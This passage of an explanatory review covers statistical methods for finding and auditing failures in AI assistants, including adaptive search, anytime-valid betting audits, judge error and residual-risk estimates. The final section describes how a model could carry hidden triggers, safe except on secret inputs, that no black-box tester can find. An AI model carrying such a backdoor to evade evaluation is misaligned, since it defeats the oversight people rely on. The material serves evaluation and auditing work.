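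Maji and Ghose Chowdhury used Thompson sampling on their airline scenarios. They multiplied each draw by an impact score, from 1 for a failed look-up to 5 for an irreversible action. They also let the program predict failures from a scenario's features, such as whether it involves a payment. With 50 tests, this method reached 86% of the maximum impact-weighted failure total, compared with 25% for allocating tests evenly. About two-thirds of the gain came from learning where the assistant fails, since a rule that used the failure rate but ignored impact reached 67%.

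The advantage was largest when tests were scarce. With 700 tests, which was most of the collection, allocating tests evenly reached 81% and the adaptive rules reached nearly 100%. The total also counts repeated failures, so a method can do well by rerunning the same few scenarios.

Adaptive rules help less when every test is about equally informative. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) always chose the prompt they expected to most reduce their uncertainty about how many prompts a model handles reliably. On two benchmarks for AI agents, one of their rules needed 43% to 44% fewer outputs than sampling the prompts evenly. On JailbreakBench, where the model refused nearly all the harmful prompts in the same way, adaptive rules offered little advantage.

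### Searching for errors about meetings

In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) built a full search loop at Microsoft to test meeting assistants, which answer questions about a meeting's transcript. A judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 on both faithfulness to the transcript and completeness. A score of 3 or less on either counted as a failure.

The search divides the work among several roles and limits what each one sees. A planner sees the earlier questions and their scores but never the transcript. In each round it writes ten plans, each naming a mental operation that the question should require, such as remembering who said something or putting events in order. The first round is only for exploration. Later plans can also take an operation that produced failures and try it on another part of the transcript, or move on from an operation that has stopped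 producing them.

A generator reads the transcript and turns each plan into a question that someone at the meeting might ask. A checking step rejects questions that have no answer in the transcript or sound like exam questions, and a filter drops those too similar to earlier ones. The assistant then answers the rest. The judge receives only the transcript, the question and the answer, not the weakness that the planner was targeting. Finally, the planner updates its notes for the next round. A run has 20 rounds and at most 200 questions, and GPT-5.2 plays every role except the assistant.

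The planner also gets a scoreboard with an upper confidence bound for each mental operation. An answer whose lower score is 4 counts as half a failure, which helps the search much as the distance between aircraft did. The system labels an operation dead after four tests without a failure. Four seems too few, because an assistant that fails on an operation 20% of the time has a 41% chance of passing all four tests.

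To see which parts mattered, Khairy and colleagues ran six versions on five transcripts, three times each.

| Version | Questions that exposed a failure | p-value against the full search |
|---|---|---|
| Full search | 7.1% | |
| Random choice of operation, no planner | 2.9% | 0.006 |
| Planner without the scoreboard | 6.2% | 0.238 |
| Judge scores faithfulness only | 5.2% | 0.004 |
| All 200 questions written at once | 4.5% | 0.001 |
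| One question per round | 6.5% | 0.379 |

The full search found about 2.5 times as many failures per question as random probing. The two found about the same number in the first round, and the search pulled ahead later, as one would expect if the planner was learning. The search also used fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) per failure, 2.1 million against 5.3 million, because judging the answers uses most of the tokens.

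Random probing is a weak baseline, though. When the researchers asked for all 200 questions at once, with no feedback, 4.5% exposed a failure. The search exposed 1.6 times as many failures, or about 14 per 200 questions compared with 9, but took nearly six times as long. Removing the scoreboard made no clear difference. The evidence therefore favours having a language model read past results and decide where to look more than it favours the upper confidence bound. All of these ratios are rough because they come from only five transcripts.

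Khairy and colleagues then ran the full search on 20 transcripts against three OpenAI models, which newer models have since overtaken. The search exposed failures with 5.2% of its questions to GPT-5.2-chat, 10.1% to GPT-4.1 and 15.3% to GPT-4.1-mini. The most common failure was turning a vague remark into a confident claim (27%), followed by giving counts or complete lists that the transcript didn't support (17%) and attributing statements to the wrong speaker (16%).

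They also put each failed question to the other models. The two weaker models failed 51% to 54% of the questions that GPT-5.2-chat had failed, while GPT-5.2-chat failed only 17% to 20% of the questions they had failed. When DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B were also tested, all five models failed the same 124 of the 1,047 questions, or 12%. If the airline replaces its assistant, it can reuse the failed questions from the last search as a first check, but it should also run a search on the new assistant.

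Some of the difference between models may be chance, since an assistant can answer a question badly once and well the next time. The published failure rates are consistent only if each model's original failures were counted without retesting, so they can't be used to tell how often GPT-5.2-chat would fail the same questions again. Half of the questions were included because GPT-4.1-mini failed them, which also biases any ranking against that model.

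### When the judge is wrong

If only 3 to 7 answers in 100 are marked as failures, even a low rate of false alarms can account for many of them. Khairy and colleagues tested their judge on 90 answers: 30 good, 30 thin and 30 deliberately damaged. Three Claude Sonnet 4 judges supplied the reference ratings. The judge being tested caught 81% of the failures, and 85% of the answers it marked as failures were failures. The researchers conclude from the 85% figure that the judge won't steer the search toward false failures.

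That figure depends on how common failures are, and they were much more common among those 90 answers than in the search. If the 30 damaged answers were the only failures, the judge raised about four false alarms on the 60 acceptable answers, or 7%. If some of the thin answers also counted as failures, its false-alarm rate was higher. A judge that wrongly fails 7% of good answers would give a perfect assistant a 7% failure rate, about the same as the 7.1% reported for the full search.

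The judge must have done better than this on the search's own questions, because it failed only 2.9% of answers under random probing. Suppose it wrongly failed 1% of good answers and caught 81% of bad ones. About 13% of the full search's failures would then be false, along with about a third of random probing's. If it wrongly failed 2% of good answers, the shares would be 26% and 68%. Either way, the search's true advantage would be greater than 2.5 times, because false alarms that affect both methods equally lower the measured ratio.

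The judge's mistakes may not affect both methods equally. The planner returns to whatever the judge has marked as a failure. If the judge often misreads questions about who raised an idea first, the planner will request more of those questions, and part of adaptive search's lead will come from the judge's mistakes. The researchers inserted one factual error into each of 239 correct answers, and the judge caught 92% of the errors. This test measures missed failures but not false alarms. To measure false alarms, people would have to read a random sample of the failures reported under both methods.

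### Many copies of one failure

The main objection to adaptive search is that it finds one input that causes a failure and then repeats it with small changes. Many of the 4,394 failures in Moss's experiment had the same cause, two identical waypoints in a row, and Moss acknowledges that some may differ only slightly. Stored routes probably seldom repeat a waypoint, which may be why the database produced no failures.

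A search can also get stuck on something that doesn't work. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) trained a model to write prompts that would make another model produce toxic text, and rewarded it for variety. The prompts succeeded 31% of the time. Without the reward for variety, the model wrote prompts made up of little more than the words "would" and "you", and none succeeded.

In the ten-category example, the search looks much worse than the even test if the airline counts the categories where it sees at least one failure. The even test finds failures in about 4.5 categories on average. The search finds 165 failures, but in fewer than two categories on average, because 20 tests have only about a 10% chance of exposing a fault that occurs 0.5% of the time.

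One remedy is to limit the credit for repeats. *ProbeLLM* offers a measure of this kind:

U = Σ min(n_k, m)

Here n_k is the number of failures found in failure mode k, and m is the most that any one mode can contribute. With m = 10 and each category treated as one mode, the airline's search would stop testing cabin changes after about 50 tests and spread the other 950 over the remaining nine categories. It would find failures in about 4.7 categories, hardly more than the even test would, because those nine are equally unlikely to fail and earlier results give no reason to prefer one of them.

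*ProbeLLM* uses the measure as a guide rather than optimising it directly, and alternates between two kinds of search. The broad search groups earlier questions by similarity, shows the tester model a typical question from each group and asks for a topic unlike any of them. The local search changes names or details in an earlier question to see whether the tested model fails related questions too. *ProbeLLM* divides the budget between the two using an upper confidence bound.

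For four models, adaptive search in *ProbeLLM* produced 10 to 19 groups of related failures, compared with 2 to 6 from existing benchmarks, with a broadly similar number of grouped failures. But a clustering program formed the groups, so two of them may share a cause. The program also left between a third and a half of the failures ungrouped in the models for which *ProbeLLM* reports the figure.

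Other rules compare the tests themselves. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025) chose new inputs by their distance from earlier inputs and those inputs' test results. They found failures with smaller testing budgets and got more varied outputs. Khairy and colleagues' filter uses cosine similarity to measure how close two questions are in meaning, and discards a question if its similarity to an earlier one exceeds 0.85. Two questions about different parts of a meeting can easily pass this filter and still expose the same weakness, such as confusing one speaker with another.

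Developers can also fix the failures the search finds and then search again. Once the airline has fixed cabin changes, the second search can run more of its tests on the other categories. But if all ten categories now fail 0.5% of the time, it will find about five failures in 1,000 tests, the same as if the tests were divided evenly among the categories.

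## The case for fixing the rules of the search instead of the questions

The airline could hire an auditor and settle only four things before testing starts: how accurate the assistant must be, how small a group of requests still matters, what risk of a false alarm is acceptable, and which formula turns passes and failures into evidence. The auditor could then choose each test based on earlier results and stop at any time. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, by Siyu Zhou, Patrick Vossler and colleagues, develops the statistics for this arrangement. It is meant for testers who can run only 10 to 50 cases, often because an expert has to check each answer, and who choose the cases as they go.

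Fixing the rules of the search instead of the questions lets the auditor look for failures nobody thought of when the rules were written, and a rejection still has a known error rate.

### Why ordinary significance tests fail

Testers usually control false alarms with a p-value, the probability of getting results at least as bad as those observed if the assistant meets the standard. If they reject the assistant when the p-value is below 5%, they will wrongly reject one that meets the standard at most 5% of the time, provided they fix the number of tests beforehand and check the p-value only once. If they check after every batch and stop once the p-value falls below 5%, each check adds another chance of a false alarm.

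Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how quickly these chances add up. The real error rate is 8% with two looks at the data, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred. With no limit on the number of looks it reaches 100%, so a tester who keeps looking can reject any hypothesis. Pocock had surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that 33 of them analysed results while the trial was still running, mostly without any rule for when to stop.

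His remedy was a stricter threshold at each look, about 1% for ten looks. But researchers have to decide the number of looks in advance, and the correction covers only the decision to stop. An adaptive auditor also changes which requests the assistant receives. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which proposes a Bayesian stopping rule for tests of language models, warns that choosing the items adaptively may invalidate the rule's decisions.

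### A bet that cannot gain on average

Zhou and colleagues replace the p-value with a running bet. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and, before each test, bets that the assistant will fail more often than the standard allows. The payouts are set so that the bet can't gain on average against an assistant that meets the standard, so a large stake is evidence that the assistant falls short. Statisticians call the running value of this bet an e-process. Its defining property is that, if the assistant meets the standard, the average stake when the auditor stops is at most 1, whatever the reason for stopping.

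Suppose the assistant must handle at least 90% of requests correctly in every group, and the auditor bets that the true figure is 70%. After each test, the auditor multiplies the stake by the result's probability at 70% accuracy divided by its probability at 90%. A failure multiplies the stake by 0.30/0.10, or 3, and a pass multiplies it by 0.70/0.90, or 7/9. If the assistant's accuracy is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, so the bet is fair. If its accuracy is higher, the auditor loses money on average.

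The auditor rejects the assistant if the stake ever reaches 20. One run might go like this:

| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Stake | 0.78 | 2.33 | 1.81 | 1.41 | 4.23 | 3.29 | 9.88 | 7.68 | 23.05 |

Four failures and five passes give 3⁴ × (7/9)⁵, or about 23, and the audit is over after nine tests.

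The number 20 comes from Ville's inequality, under which a bet of this kind has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20 if the system is sound. If the chance were 6%, an auditor who stopped on reaching 20 would end up with at least 0.06 × 20 = 1.2 on average, because the stake can never go below zero to offset those wins. That is impossible, because the bet starts at 1 and can't gain on average. The same argument rules out any chance above 5%, however often the auditor looks. For an error rate of α, the stopping value is 1/α.

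The auditor can switch categories for the same reason. If every category meets the standard, the next bet can't gain on average whichever category it concerns, so the auditor can test refunds three times, move to cabin changes and keep multiplying the same stake. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* counts a campaign of a hundred linked probes as a single trial, because the probes aren't independent or alike. The e-process can use all hundred results, since each bet only has to be fair or unfavourable given what came before it.

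The auditor has to set each bet before seeing the result. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) simulated 10,000 audits of a fair coin, each lasting up to 500 tosses and stopping early if the evidence against the coin reached 20. With the alternative set in advance, 4.2% of the audits wrongly rejected the coin. When the simulation picked whichever alternative best fitted the tosses already seen, 22.5% did.

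Stopping early can also save a lot of tests. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) compares two ways to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with about a 5% risk of error in each direction. The best test with a fixed number of tosses needs 280. A sequential test that rejects the fair coin when the likelihood ratio of biased to fair reaches 20, and accepts it when the ratio falls to 1/20, needs about 139 tosses on average, whichever coin it is.

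### Choosing how much to bet

If cabin changes have 70% accuracy, the auditor's stake grows by about 17% per test and typically reaches 20 after a little more than 20 tests. If their accuracy is 85%, they still fall short of the 90% standard, but the stake shrinks by about 5% per test. The bet on 70% makes money in the long run only against groups with accuracy below about 81%. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, notes that in general the efficiency lost by being able to stop at any time depends partly on how well the bet matches the true effect.

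Zhou and colleagues therefore let the auditor re-estimate the failure rate from past results before each new bet. They also address a second problem: an auditor may take a while to find the weak group. In the example, 40 straight passes in sound categories reduce the stake to about 1/23,000. If the auditor then discovers cabin changes, the stake will need about 85 more tests to reach 20.

The solution is to divide the initial stake among bets that start at different times. If the auditor had reserved a fiftieth of the stake for a bet starting on test 41, that bet alone would have reached 20 after about 45 tests. The total remains a valid e-process because each part is one. But an auditor who finds the weak group immediately has a smaller stake on it.

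### Two opposed hypotheses

The bet described so far tests what Zhou and colleagues call the model's null hypothesis: every group of inputs that makes up at least a share ε of the total meets the required accuracy q. Writing μ(S) for the share of inputs in group S and V(S) for the system's accuracy on that group, the hypothesis is:

V(S) ≥ q for every S with μ(S) ≥ ε

A single failing group makes the hypothesis false. When the stake reaches 20, the auditor can reject the hypothesis without knowing exactly which group is failing or how badly.

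An audit in which the stake never reaches 20 doesn't show that the assistant is sound, because the auditor may have stopped too soon. Zhou and colleagues add the auditor's null hypothesis so that an audit can pass a system as well as reject it. Under this hypothesis, this auditor's strategy will find a failing group at some point within a budget of m tests and choose only failing groups from then on. Rejecting the hypothesis means the assistant has passed this particular audit.

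The second bet is the opposite one, that the system is more accurate than required. If the auditor bets on 98% accuracy against the required 90%, each pass multiplies the stake by about 1.09 and each failure divides it by 5. The stake reaches 20 times its starting value after 36 passes in a row, and each failure adds about 19 to the number of passes needed.

This bet can't start until test m. Before then, an auditor who is about to find a failing group may have exactly the same results as one who never will. Zhou and colleagues prove that any valid statistical test has at most a 5% chance of passing a system before that point, even if the system deserves to pass. With m = 40, the assistant in this example could pass after its 75th test at the earliest.

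The audit ends when either stake reaches 20. Running both bets doesn't raise the 5% error rate to 10%, because the hypotheses can't both be true. If every group meets the standard, no strategy can find a group that fails it.

Both hypotheses can be false, though, if a failing group exists and the auditor doesn't find it. The assistant may then correctly pass the audit and still be unsound. The hypotheses become exact opposites only if the auditor's strategy is "asymptotically consistent", meaning that whenever a failing group exists, the assistant's accuracy on the groups the auditor chooses eventually settles below the threshold. For such an auditor, as m grows without limit, passing the audit comes to mean that the assistant is sound on every group of size ε or more.

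Random sampling combined with a model that learns to predict accuracy can satisfy this condition, as can some bandit algorithms. But the theorem concerns the limit and doesn't establish how large m must be in practice. An experienced human tester may find a failing group much faster than any of these strategies but has no such guarantee. Zhou and colleagues suggest using expert knowledge to direct the early tests and a data-driven method to make sure the search eventually covers everything.

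### Audits of simulated and real errors

In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues used GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions, and simulated a system's right and wrong answers so that they knew where it was weak. The required accuracy was 85%, and biology and physics always met it. Chemistry, which has 187 of the questions, varied between four versions of the system. They lowered its accuracy to 25–40% in one version, 50–75% in another and 60–77% in a third, with accuracy in each range depending on the educational level of the question. In the fourth, it was 92–96%. They set ε to 5% and m to 40, allowed at most 250 questions per audit, and ran each version 100 times.

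The adaptive auditor was a program that did not have access to the subject labels. After each result, it retrained a set of small neural networks to predict from a question's text whether the system would answer it correctly. It then chose from the 5% of questions with the lowest predicted accuracy if those predictions were below 85%, and otherwise explored more widely. The researchers compared it with an auditor that sampled evenly across the known categories, one that learned where to look from 30 extra questions and then stopped learning, and an "oracle" that knew where the weakness was.

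The oracle could reject a flawed system after as few as 15 to 25 questions. The paper's headline figure of 20 observations falls within that range, so it probably applies best to auditors who already have a good idea of where the system fails. Without that knowledge, the adaptive auditor needed more questions, but it caught flawed systems considerably more often than the two auditors whose strategies were fixed in advance. It did best when it both re-estimated the failure rate and divided its stake among different starting times.

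The two fixed strategies often passed the flawed systems. When the system had no weak group, no method rejected it and all usually passed it, but the adaptive audits took substantially longer because the auditor kept choosing the questions that looked hardest. Changing m to 10 or 70 made little difference to how the methods compared.

The second experiment used real errors. A language model had extracted information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from 81 clinical notes, and human experts had labelled the same notes in 28 categories. The model agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in the worst category. Eleven categories fell below the 83% threshold. Each category made up 3.6% of the data, and a group had to contain at least 5%, so any failing group had to include parts of at least two categories.

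Over 40 runs of up to 400 comparisons each, the same version of the adaptive method again rejected the system most often and with the fewest tests, apart from an auditor that was told which categories were weak. The adaptive method tended to test less accurate categories more often (rank correlation −0.84). A third experiment, on simulated errors in identifying birds from photographs, gave similar results. All the auditors were programs, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with human testers.

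Researchers have also tried sequential tests on related problems. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) uses one to check whether a model's behaviour has changed from an earlier version. González Lara, Dulce Rubio and colleagues (2025), in *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy*, checked whether software leaks more about individuals than its privacy guarantee permits, and cut the number of samples needed from 50,000 to a few hundred. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential fairness auditing with limited output access*, argue that sequential methods particularly suit outside auditors, because these auditors can often make only a limited number of queries.

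### Rare requests and artificial groups

Suppose cabin changes are 1% of the airline's requests and the assistant mishandles 40% of them, while each of the other requests has a 0.5% chance of failing. With ε at 5%, cabin changes are too rare to count as a group. The worst group large enough to count contains all the cabin changes and four times as many other requests. Its accuracy is about 92%, so the assistant meets the 90% standard. The airline could lower ε to 1% without affecting the 5% error rate, but the auditor would have many more groups to search and a pass would be harder to trust. An ε of 1% would still be far too high to catch a failure that affects one request in 50,000.

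The definition of a group can also make the standard too strict, because it includes any set of inputs, however artificial. Suppose an assistant always gives the same answer to the same request and gets 1% of requests wrong. A group made up of those requests and four times as many that it gets right is 5% of the total and has 80% accuracy, so the assistant fails the 90% standard despite handling 99% of requests correctly. An assistant that fails at random 1% of the time, whatever the request, easily meets the standard.

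An auditor can exploit such a group only by predicting which requests will fail, so the same written standard becomes stricter in practice as auditors get better at prediction. The airline could avoid this by listing the groups that count, but then it would again depend on a list that somebody had to think of in advance.

### Drawing tests from the chosen group

Once the auditor has chosen a group, they must draw the test from it at random. This is a serious restriction, since human testers usually write the hardest case they can think of. Suppose the assistant handles 95% of real cabin-change requests correctly but only 60% of the trick requests a clever tester would write. If the tester bets on cabin changes and submits only trick requests, the stake will typically reach 20 after about a dozen tests, even though the assistant meets the standard for cabin changes as a whole.

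The tester has found a real weakness in this case, but hasn't shown that it affects a group as large as ε. The same problem arises when a language model writes the tests. Zhou and colleagues say that the conclusion then applies to the mix of inputs the model generates, which may differ from what real users send. A failing group may be rarer among the airline's customers than in the tests, and a pass applies only to the inputs the model generates.

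The auditor also can't use the results to estimate the assistant's average accuracy, because a tester following a hunch can't say how likely each question was to be chosen. *CELEUS* (2026) can make this estimate while choosing tests adaptively and letting the tester stop at any time, but it requires a fixed pool of questions and a known probability of selecting each one. It uses these probabilities to correct for the questions it picks more often, and reaches a given precision with 54–62% fewer evaluated samples than the methods it was compared with.

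### A pass from a weak auditor

The rules limit the chance of rejecting a sound system to 5%, but they don't guarantee any particular chance of catching a flawed one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* shows how to calculate the effect. If an auditor would reject 90% of flawed assistants and 5% of sound ones, a run without a rejection lowers the odds that the assistant is flawed by a factor of 9.5. If the auditor would reject only 20% of flawed assistants, the factor is 1.2, so the airline learns almost nothing from the run.

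The paper recommends measuring the first of these rates on a reference model known to have the problem, and notes that almost no laboratory reports it. It also recommends that testers register their sampling strategy in advance, a step that Zhou and colleagues' method is designed to make unnecessary. An airline that lets the auditor improvise has more reason to measure the auditor's skill, because no one else can assess a strategy that isn't written down.

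Two competent auditors can also reach different verdicts under the same rules. One might try cabin changes early and reject the assistant after 25 tests, while the other passes it after 90. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) warns that stopping points that depend on the results can vary from run to run and make a test harder to reproduce.

### Errors by the judge

All of these guarantees apply to the judge's verdicts, which may not match what the assistant did. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give the conversion. If the true failure rate is r, the judge will report a rate of:

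F + (T − F) × r

Here T is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and F is the share of good answers that it wrongly fails. Plausible values for the judge that Khairy and colleagues used for meeting assistants are T = 81% and F = 7%. With these values, an airline assistant with a true failure rate of 10%, exactly at the limit, would appear to fail 14.4% of the time. The stake would grow by about 10% per test on average, when it should not grow at all. Any assistant with a true failure rate above about 4% could face more than a 5% risk of wrongful rejection.

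The auditor can correct for this by setting the limit in the bet at 14.4%, with an extra margin because T and F are estimated from a small set of human-labelled answers. But this correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate in every group. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that some popular attacks on language models owe much of their apparent success to the judge's false alarms. As in the meeting-assistant search, an adaptive auditor may drift towards requests that the judge misreads, where F is higher than in the labelled set.

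When the standard is strict, the choice of judge can also decide whether a model passes. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models. The measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while human labels gave 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. With a limit of 5%, an auditor could reject a model using one of these judges and pass it using another. An audit of 20 to 50 tests is small enough for the airline to have people judge every answer.

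## How much of the space of failures each method reaches

A template misses whatever its author left out, and a search can miss failures that earlier results didn't point to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a risk may not be low even if testers found no sign of it, since they often miss faults, especially when they have limited access or resources. Testers can sometimes calculate or estimate how much they have missed.

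### Covering every pair of values

Suppose the airline writes a template with six slots: the kind of request, the cabin, the number of flights, the ticket type, the payment method and the customer's tone. Each slot has five possible values, so the template can produce 5⁶ = 15,625 different requests. If that is too many to run, the airline can use a 2-way covering array, a smaller set in which every value of each slot appears at least once with every value of every other slot. *TestifAI* (2026) explains that such an array guarantees every pair of values but leaves the rest of each combination unconstrained.

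Here, 25 tests are enough to cover every pair of values in any two slots. If the values in each slot are numbered from 0 to 4, the first two slots can run through all 25 pairs (a, b). The other four slots then hold a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b and a + 4b, each replaced by its remainder after division by 5. The values in any two slots determine a and b, so those two slots show a different pair in each of the 25 tests and cover all 25 possible pairs. Fewer tests could not, because each test covers only one pair for any two slots.

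Say the assistant breaks the cabin rule whenever a customer asks to change cabin and the reservation has two flights. One of the 25 tests has both values, so the airline will see the failure. With 25 tests picked at random, the airline would have only a 64% chance of seeing it.

The advantage almost disappears if the failure needs a third value, such as payment by voucher. The 25 tests include only 20% of the possible triples and 4% of the combinations of four values, while 25 random tests include an average of 18% of the triples. The airline could cover every triple with 125 tests and every combination of four values (4-way coverage) with 625. *STELLAR* (2026), a framework for testing applications built on language models, uses 4-way coverage as one of its baselines because the full set of combinations is too large to run.

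*High-quality Conversational Systems* (Ackerman, Anaby-Tavor and colleagues at IBM, 2022) uses covering arrays to test chatbots. It cites earlier work on conventional software in which testing all pairs typically detected 47% to 97% of the bugs. The rate for language models may fall outside that range because their answers vary from run to run. If the assistant mishandles two-flight cabin changes 20% of the time, a single output for the relevant test will miss the fault 80% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the airline would need 14 outputs per test, or 350 in all.

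No choice of combinations helps if the template's author didn't think of the relevant slot. Suppose the assistant fails when a customer has changed her surname since booking. If the template has no slot for this, all 15,625 requests miss the fault. Ackerman and colleagues say that nobody can predict what users will ask or how they will phrase it. Before release, they test variations such as spelling mistakes and requests that are hard to assign to one topic. They deal with new topics mainly after release, using logs of real conversations. For example, users of a COVID-19 chatbot asked about quarantine early in the pandemic and about vaccines and boosters later.

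### Estimating what remains unseen

*STELLAR* compares how varied the failures from different methods are by pooling all the failures, grouping similar ones and counting how many groups each method reached. This shows which method reached more groups, but it leaves out any failure that no method found. Software testers can estimate how likely they are to meet something new, using a method they borrowed from ecology.

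Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treats testing as a survey of species. An ecologist who catches 1,000 insects will miss many rare species, and the species caught only once carry most of the information about them. A tester can treat a program's behaviours in the same way. If f₁ behaviours appeared exactly once in n tests, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next test will show a new behaviour is:

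U = f₁/n

We can see why by setting aside one of the n tests. It showed a behaviour that none of the others did only if that behaviour appeared exactly once, which is true of f₁ of the n tests. The next test should therefore show something new about f₁/n of the time.

Böhme demonstrates this with a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs. The fuzzer tested libjpeg-turbo, which reads image files, and recorded the path each input took through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had recorded 447 paths exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, it had recorded 95 paths exactly once, and the estimated chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. No input had crashed the program. An input that did would take a new path, so the estimated chance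 that the next input would cause a crash was no more than 0.8 in a million.

Suppose the airline draws 1,000 requests at random and finds 40 failures of 12 types, five of which appear once. The estimated chance that the next request will expose a new type is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses the same estimate to study factual errors, gives a guarantee for independent draws from one source. With 95% confidence, the error is at most:

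1/n + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / n)

For 1,000 tests this is 16 percentage points, which makes the guarantee useless for an estimate of 0.5%. Even with a million tests it is about 0.5 points. The actual error is usually much smaller, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible mix of failures. Chance would typically change a count of five by two or three, so the airline could reasonably put the figure below 1%.

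The estimate also depends on how the airline sorts its failures. In the fuzzing example, software identifies each path, but the airline's testers have to decide whether two bad answers are of the same type. If they sort more finely, more types will appear only once and the estimate will rise. The estimate also covers only failures that the source of the tests can reveal, as Böhme notes about the inputs his fuzzer could generate. If the airline keeps drawing from its six-slot template, the estimate will eventually fall to zero even though the surname fault remains.

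One test can also reveal many new behaviours at once, which makes the estimate too high. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), the 100th run of an imaginary program reaches rarely used code, and the number of code elements seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing 1,021 by the 100 runs gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such element. There are 3, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, this reduced the median error to about a fifth. The airline could use the same correction if its assistant makes several new mistakes in one dialogue.

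Adaptive search causes a more serious problem, because the next test no longer comes from the same source as the earlier ones. The ten-category search described earlier spread 200 tests evenly and then ran 800 on cabin changes. Suppose all the cabin-change failures are of one type, and the first 200 tests also found one failure of a second type in another category. That second type has appeared once, so the estimate after 200 tests is 1/200, or 0.5%. After the other 800 tests it is 1/1,000, or 0.1%, even though the airline has learned nothing more about the other nine categories.

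A search may also get better at finding failures as it runs. Many fuzzers save inputs that reach new code and alter them further, which makes the fuzzer more likely to reach a particular error later. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the usual estimators substantially understate the remaining risk for such fuzzers. An engineer who relied on one of these estimators might have to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the level of risk she thought she already had.

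The fuzzer in the libjpeg-turbo example adapts in this way. Böhme also estimated the total number of paths it could reach, by adding roughly f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already found, where f₂ is the number of paths seen exactly twice. After one day, his figures imply a total of about 5,200. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392. (This formula tends to give low totals even without feedback, so adaptation may explain only part of the gap.)

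Corrections for adaptive search are still poor. Lee and Böhme tried three estimators on the same eight programs with a fuzzer that used feedback. One was too low by at least a factor of 100 on every program. The other two were too high, on average by factors of about 30 and 70. A tester can use those two as cautious limits, but could then continue a search long after it has stopped being useful.

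### Failures scattered without a pattern

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers a model that behaves exactly like a safe one except on a small set of inputs, called triggers. If a randomly drawn test has a one in 10,000 chance of being a trigger, the detection formula from the first section gives 1,000 random tests about a 10% chance of hitting one. A 95% chance takes about 30,000 tests.

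He then constructs a case in which an adaptive tester can do no better. A hash function assigns each input a number between 0 and 1 that has no visible relation to its content, and the triggers are the inputs with numbers below ε. He chooses the function so that knowing the numbers of the inputs already tried doesn't help predict the next one. Each new test therefore has probability ε of hitting a trigger, however the tester chose it. The expected number of hits in m tests is mε, and the chance of at least one hit can't be higher than that. With 1,000 tests, even the best search has at most a 10% chance, compared with 9.5% for random sampling.

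The search fails here because the result for one input gives no information about any other. It can beat random sampling only if the failures have some structure. A near miss may then point towards a failure, as the distance between aircraft did in the collision tests, or one failure may lead the tester to others close by.

Suppose an AI system fails on one airline request in 10,000, and every failure involves rebooking after a cancelled flight. If these rebooking requests make up 1% of all requests, the system fails on 1% of them. Finding the first failure takes about 10,000 tests on average, unless near misses or the tester's own knowledge suggest focusing on rebooking sooner. Once the tester has found one failure and recognised the category, finding the next takes about 100 tests.

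Many ordinary weaknesses seem to have this kind of structure, like the ones in Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's airline tests. A secret phrase that somebody has trained a model to react to may have much less, because an almost correct phrase may have no effect. Adaptive search should therefore help more with ordinary weaknesses than with deliberately hidden ones.

Srivastava also asks how accurately a tester can estimate a model's risk in real use. Let δ be the share of real inputs that are triggers, and L the difference in average harm between triggers and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. A tester who samples at random can't tell a model with triggers from a safe one unless a test hits a trigger. On at least one of the two models, the tester's average error must be at least:

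(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

One of his examples is a self-driving car that developers tested mostly on clear roads and then sold to someone in a snowy region. Suppose snow appears in one test in 10,000 but on half of this driver's trips, and the car always fails in snow. After 1,000 random tests, the average error is at least 11 percentage points.

For an adaptive tester, the corresponding bound is:

(εL/4) × (1 − mε)

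This limit is much weaker because it contains ε instead of δ. With ε at one in 10,000, L at 1 and 1,000 tests, it is only about 0.002 percentage points. Someone who declared the model safe without running any tests would be wrong by 0.01 percentage points on average. The hash function scatters the triggers evenly, so on average real users encounter them as rarely as testers do.

The adaptive bound therefore doesn't show that a search would miss a fault that is rare in tests but common in use. A tester who can choose the conditions can include snow. Srivastava has to add an assumption from cryptography to construct triggers that are common in use but that no adaptive tester can find. The assumption is that the environment in which the model runs has a secret key for making triggers, and that the tester doesn't have it.

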